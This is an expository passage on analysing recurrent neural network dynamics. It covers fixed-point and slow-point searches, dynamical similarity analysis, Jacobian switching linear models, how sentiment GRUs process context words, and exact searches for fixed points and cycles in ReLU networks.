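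DSA can show that two networks differ without identifying their attractors. It can also give a positive distance for systems that differ only in their coordinates. The matrices [ 0.5, 0 ; 0, 0.9 ] and [ 0.5, 1 ; 0, 0.9 ] describe the same dynamics after a change of coordinates, but that change involves stretching, and their distance is at least 0.4. Ostrow and colleagues note that C can range over all invertible matrices if the only question is whether two systems are equivalent. The fitted matrix can also mix the network's own dynamics with the effects of its input. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version that separates the two.

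### Different shapes, same fixed points

Conversely, rescaling a coordinate can change the clusters without changing the number of fixed points or their eigenvalues. The two-unit network described earlier stores two bits near the corners of a square. If we stretch one coordinate fivefold and rewrite the update map accordingly, the attractors lie near (±5, ±1). K-means with two clusters will then always separate the left pair from the right pair, while in the original square it could just as well separate the top from the bottom.

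Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, looked for such differences in trained networks. For each task, they trained 2,880 networks, covering every combination of four architectures, two types of unit (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four regularization strengths, with 30 random seeds per combination. They first measured how well a linear transformation could align the visited states of each pair of networks. Although all the networks performed the same flip-flop task, they grouped by architecture and type of unit.

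To compare the fixed points, they turned each network into a graph by starting it 100 times close to each fixed point and recording how often it ended at each of the others. The graphs were very similar across architectures. Every network stored the eight memories in eight stable fixed points, with saddles directing the state from one to another.

The similarity between networks is not complete. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to leave networks with an unusual number of fixed points out of the comparison. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they are the ones most likely to work differently. On another task, in which a context signal determines which of two noisy inputs the network must add up, all architectures formed approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of the fixed points differed between tanh and ReLU networks. The gated networks also had many more eigenvalues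 near 1 than the plain ones.

Comparing shapes can hide the effect of training. On this addition task, an untrained network could resemble a trained one more closely than two trained networks with different units resembled each other. Ostrow and colleagues later compared 240 flip-flop networks with DSA and found distances close to zero, regardless of architecture. Their result agrees with the fixed-point graphs, even though DSA does not search for fixed points.

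### Choosing the input to freeze

Fixed points depend on the frozen input, so a search needs a rule for choosing that input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set an input to zero if it varied during a trial and kept it if it stayed constant. For the flip-flop and sine wave tasks, this rule gives the same inputs that Sussillo and Barak chose.

If the constant inputs change between phases of a trial, each phase needs its own fixed-point search. Jamkhandi and colleagues examined a memory task with context, stimulus, memory and response phases. The states moved from a single central fixed point towards several others, one for each target, which formed an approximate ring. In each phase, the fixed points of the network they had fitted to simulated activity closely resembled those of the original network, at least in their plots.

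Searching under every input that occurs may still not be enough. Suppose a single unit follows

h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + u(t)),

where u is either 0.6 or −0.6. With the input held at 0.6, every state goes to 0.99, and with the input held at −0.6, every state goes to −0.99. Neither map can store a bit. But if the two inputs alternate at every step, a state that starts at 0.9 continues to move between about 0.98 and 0.88, and one that starts at −0.9 does the same with the signs reversed. The unit therefore remembers its original sign. If each input lasts 20 steps, it forgets.

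A search on the composed map for an input of 0.6 followed by an input of −0.6 finds both of these attractors. This works for any input that repeats after a few steps, but each sequence needs its own composed map.

### Missing points and irrelevant points

A search from sampled starting states cannot prove that it has found every fixed point. If a fraction p of starting states leads to a particular point, n independent descents all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Sussillo and Barak used 600 descents for the flip-flop, which gives a 55% chance of missing a point with p = 0.1%.

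We can estimate how much is missing by counting the fixed points that only one descent reached. Dividing that count by the number of descents gives roughly the probability that another descent would find a new point. This Good-Turing estimate applies only to points that descents from the same pool of starting states can reach. It does not work for a line or surface of slow points, because almost every descent there ends somewhere new.

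Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, mention an alternative by Katz and Reggia (2017) that uses directional fibers. A directional fiber consists of the states whose velocity lies along one chosen direction c, forwards or backwards:

G(h) = r c for some number r.

At a fixed point the velocity is zero, so the equation holds with r = 0 for any c. Every fixed point therefore lies on the fiber, which is normally a curve. Following this curve and noting where r reaches zero gives the fixed points one after another.

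Sussillo and Barak's two-variable system with a saddle is a convenient example. For c = (1, 0), the second component of the velocity, h₁/2 − h₂, must be zero, so the fiber is the line h₂ = h₁/2. Along it,

r = (1 − h₁²) h₁/2,

which is zero at h₁ = −1, 0 and 1. Following the line in both directions from (0.2, 0.1), where gradient descent on q reached only the saddle, therefore finds all three fixed points. In other systems, the fiber can consist of several separate curves, and a researcher who follows only one may miss the points on the others.

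A search can also return real fixed points that the network never approaches. Comparing each point's distance to the nearest visited state with the typical distance between visited states helps identify them. But a distant point may still be useful. In the sine-wave network, the state never came near the fixed point, yet the linear model at that point correctly predicted the frequency.

### Between the fixed points

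Away from a fixed point, it is unclear which linear model to use, and the usual choice is the one from the nearest fixed point. To measure how well this works, Smith and colleagues trained GRUs with 100 units on the flip-flop task and plain networks with 128 units on the addition task with two noisy inputs. At each step, they used the linear model from the nearest fixed or slow point to predict the next state from the network's true current state. The average error was 29% of the length of the state vector on the flip-flop task and 39% on the addition task. When they ran the linear models for many steps without correction, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged.

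They propose training the network together with a linear approximation of itself, which they call a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system. The approximation has its own state a(t). At each step, a small additional network E chooses a point e = E(a(t−1)) around which to linearize, and the state becomes

a(t) = e + J (a(t−1) − e) + B (x(t) − x*).

Here x* is the frozen input, and J and B are the matrices of partial derivatives of the update map F with respect to the hidden state and the input, evaluated at (e, x*). Training penalizes |e − F(e, x*)|², which makes e approach a fixed point, and |a(t) − h(t)|², which keeps the approximation close to the network.

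| Task | Nearest fixed point, one step ahead | Joint training, whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit flip-flop | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Adding up one of two inputs | 0.385 | 0.009 |

These relative errors are averages over ten runs. Joint training did much better, even though its linear approximation was run through entire 25-step trials, which is harder.

Joint training can change the network it is supposed to explain. An ordinary GRU solved the flip-flop task with stable fixed points at the corners of a cube and saddles between them. A jointly trained GRU had eight fixed points with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1, and the points between the corners were no longer saddles. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of a fully trained ordinary GRU. On the addition task, however, joint training left the fixed points largely unchanged. Because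 of this risk, the method is better suited to producing a network that is easy to analyze than to explaining an existing one.

Smith and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey reaching through a maze. The approximation could switch between linear systems, but it used practically the same one at every step of all trials. In this case, a single linear system described the fitted network's movement dynamics well.

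### A new word at every step

Choosing which input to freeze is especially difficult with text. The Yelp reviews have a vocabulary of about 90,000 words, so a network has about 90,000 maps for single words and 8.1 billion for pairs. Freezing the input at zero revealed the line attractor in the sentiment networks, but this method cannot explain how they process a phrase such as "not bad".

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) measured how much word order matters by shuffling the words in each review. The accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4%, almost to the level of a model that ignores word order. Movement along the line attractor explains how the network adds up good and bad words, but not this difference in accuracy.

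They therefore examined the network away from its fixed points. Let h_m be the state after a word such as "not". For the next word x,

h(t) ≈ F(h_m, 0) + B(h_m) x,

where B(h_m) is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input at that state. If B(h_m) differs from B on the line attractor, the first word has changed how the network will respond to the next one. Among the 10,000 most common words, those that changed B strongly included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". The list also contained some less obvious ones, such as "two" and "poisoning".

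Words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, and it takes 5 to 10 steps to return. The network normally reads another 5 to 10 words in that time, so in ordinary text the state may rarely settle on the line. The displacements lie almost entirely in a plane, which accounts for 96.2% of their variance. This plane does not show up in the two directions in which the states vary most overall, so keeping only those two before clustering would hide the effect of "not", just as it would hide part of the switching in Ceni and colleagues' two-bit network.

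Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added the effects they had found to the model that ignores word order. The expanded model recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage over the original model, which is good evidence that they had identified most of what the network does with context. The same approach works for any network with a differentiable update map, since it linearizes around visited states and needs a fixed point only for comparison.

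### Eigenvalues on the stability boundary

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearizing a network around a fixed point. If the point is hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1 (or, in continuous time, a real part of exactly 0), the network and its linear model behave alike in a small enough region around it. The theorem does not give the size of that region.

The theorem does not cover the maps h − h³, h + h³ and h, which all have a fixed point at 0 with an eigenvalue of 1. Nearby states approach 0 under h − h³, move away under h + h³ and stay where they are under h. The linear model is the same for all three maps and predicts that nearby states stay where they are.

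Fixed-point analysis can also miscount attractors when an eigenvalue is close to 1. For example, the map tanh(μh) has eigenvalue μ at its fixed point 0, and it goes from one attractor to two as μ rises above 1. When μ is close to 1, a small error in the Jacobian can therefore change the apparent number of attractors. Such an error might arise because the search stopped at a slow point slightly to one side of the fixed point.

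Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possible theoretical problem but write that it has not seemed to cause major difficulties in practice. That is reassuring because a network that stores a continuous value needs eigenvalues close to 1, and memory tasks are among the main uses of the method. It is still worth checking directly by displacing the state in both directions along the eigenvector with the eigenvalue near 1, then running the full network for as long as the task lasts. If the displacement persists, the network can use it as a memory, whatever the exact eigenvalue.

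### Cycles, chaos and exact searches

A network with a cycle and one with a chaotic attractor can have similar fixed points. The maps 3.3x(1−x) and 3.6x(1−x) each have two fixed points, both unstable. One is at 0, and the other is near 0.7, with an eigenvalue of −1.3 for the first map and −1.6 for the second. Almost every state between 0 and 1 ends up on a two-step cycle under the first map and moves chaotically under the second.

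To find cycles of length k, we can minimize ½|F^k(h) − h|², where F^k is the map applied k times. This also finds fixed points and any cycles whose length divides k. For the first map, it finds the cycle between 0.48 and 0.82, which is stable because the product of the slopes there is −0.29. Detecting chaos requires a different measurement, the largest Lyapunov exponent. For the second map, this exponent is about 0.18, so a small difference between two states grows by about 20% per step on average.

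Networks with ReLU units allow an exact search. Consider the update

h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + b).

Each unit is either on, when its summed input is positive, or off. As long as the same units are on, the map is linear and its fixed point follows from

h = D(W h + b), so h = (I − DW)⁻¹ D b,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for the rest. The solution is a fixed point of the network only if it switches on exactly the units we assumed. (If I − DW has no inverse, there may be no solution or a whole line of them.)

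Suppose two units inhibit each other, with

h₁′ = ReLU(1 − 2h₂) and h₂′ = ReLU(1 − 2h₁).

There are four patterns to check:

| Units assumed on | Solution | Units it switches on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1/3, 1/3) | both | unstable fixed point |
| only the first | (1, 0) | only the first | attractor |
| only the second | (0, 1) | only the second | attractor |
| neither | (0, 0) | both | not a fixed point |

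The list of fixed points is complete, which no sampled search could guarantee, but it omits an attractor that is a two-step cycle. The state (0, 0) goes to (1, 1), which goes back to (0, 0), and nearby states join this cycle. To find the cycle exactly, we assume one pattern for each of its two steps, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

The number of patterns doubles with each added unit, as does the number of boxes in a two-interval grid. The algorithm SCYFI ("searcher for cycles and fixed points") avoids trying them all. If a solution does not fit the assumed pattern, SCYFI next tries the pattern of units that the solution switches on. In the example, the failed guess "neither" leads directly to "both", which gives the fixed point at (1/3, 1/3). Restarting from random patterns finds further points and cycles, but the search generally can't guarantee finding them all without trying every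 pattern.

A low-rank weight matrix makes a complete search practical for larger networks. If W has rank R, the summed inputs Wh + b lie in an R-dimensional space. The N boundaries where a unit switches on or off divide this space into at most

1 + N + N(N−1)/2 + …

regions, where the last term is the number of ways to choose R units out of N. For 100 units and rank 2, this gives 5,051 patterns instead of about 10³⁰. Neither kind of exact search works for tanh networks, LSTMs or standard GRUs, because their maps are not made of linear pieces.

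### The methods side by side

The following table assumes that the search for fixed points starts from visited states and uses a frozen input suited to the task:

| Structure | Clustering typically returns | A fixed-point search typically returns | Useful further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point attractor | a dense cluster, if the inputs let the state settle there | a fixed point with all eigenvalue magnitudes below 1 | displace the state and see whether it returns |
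| Saddle | nothing, or a small cluster if inputs steer states towards it | a fixed point with eigenvalue magnitudes both below and above 1 | start the network on either side along an unstable direction |
| Line attractor | one long cluster, or as many pieces as the settings produce | a row of slow points, each with an eigenvalue near 1 | measure the drift over the length of the task |
| Cycle | a ring, or several clusters visited in a fixed order | often an unstable fixed point inside the cycle, but not the cycle itself | run the network for longer, or search the map applied k times |
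| Ghost | a cluster where the state moves slowly | a slow point, which a strict threshold discards | lengthen the delay and see whether the state leaves |
| Contracting network under random input | clusters that reflect the latest inputs, or no clear groups | one stable fixed point for each frozen input | start two copies in different states and give them the same input |
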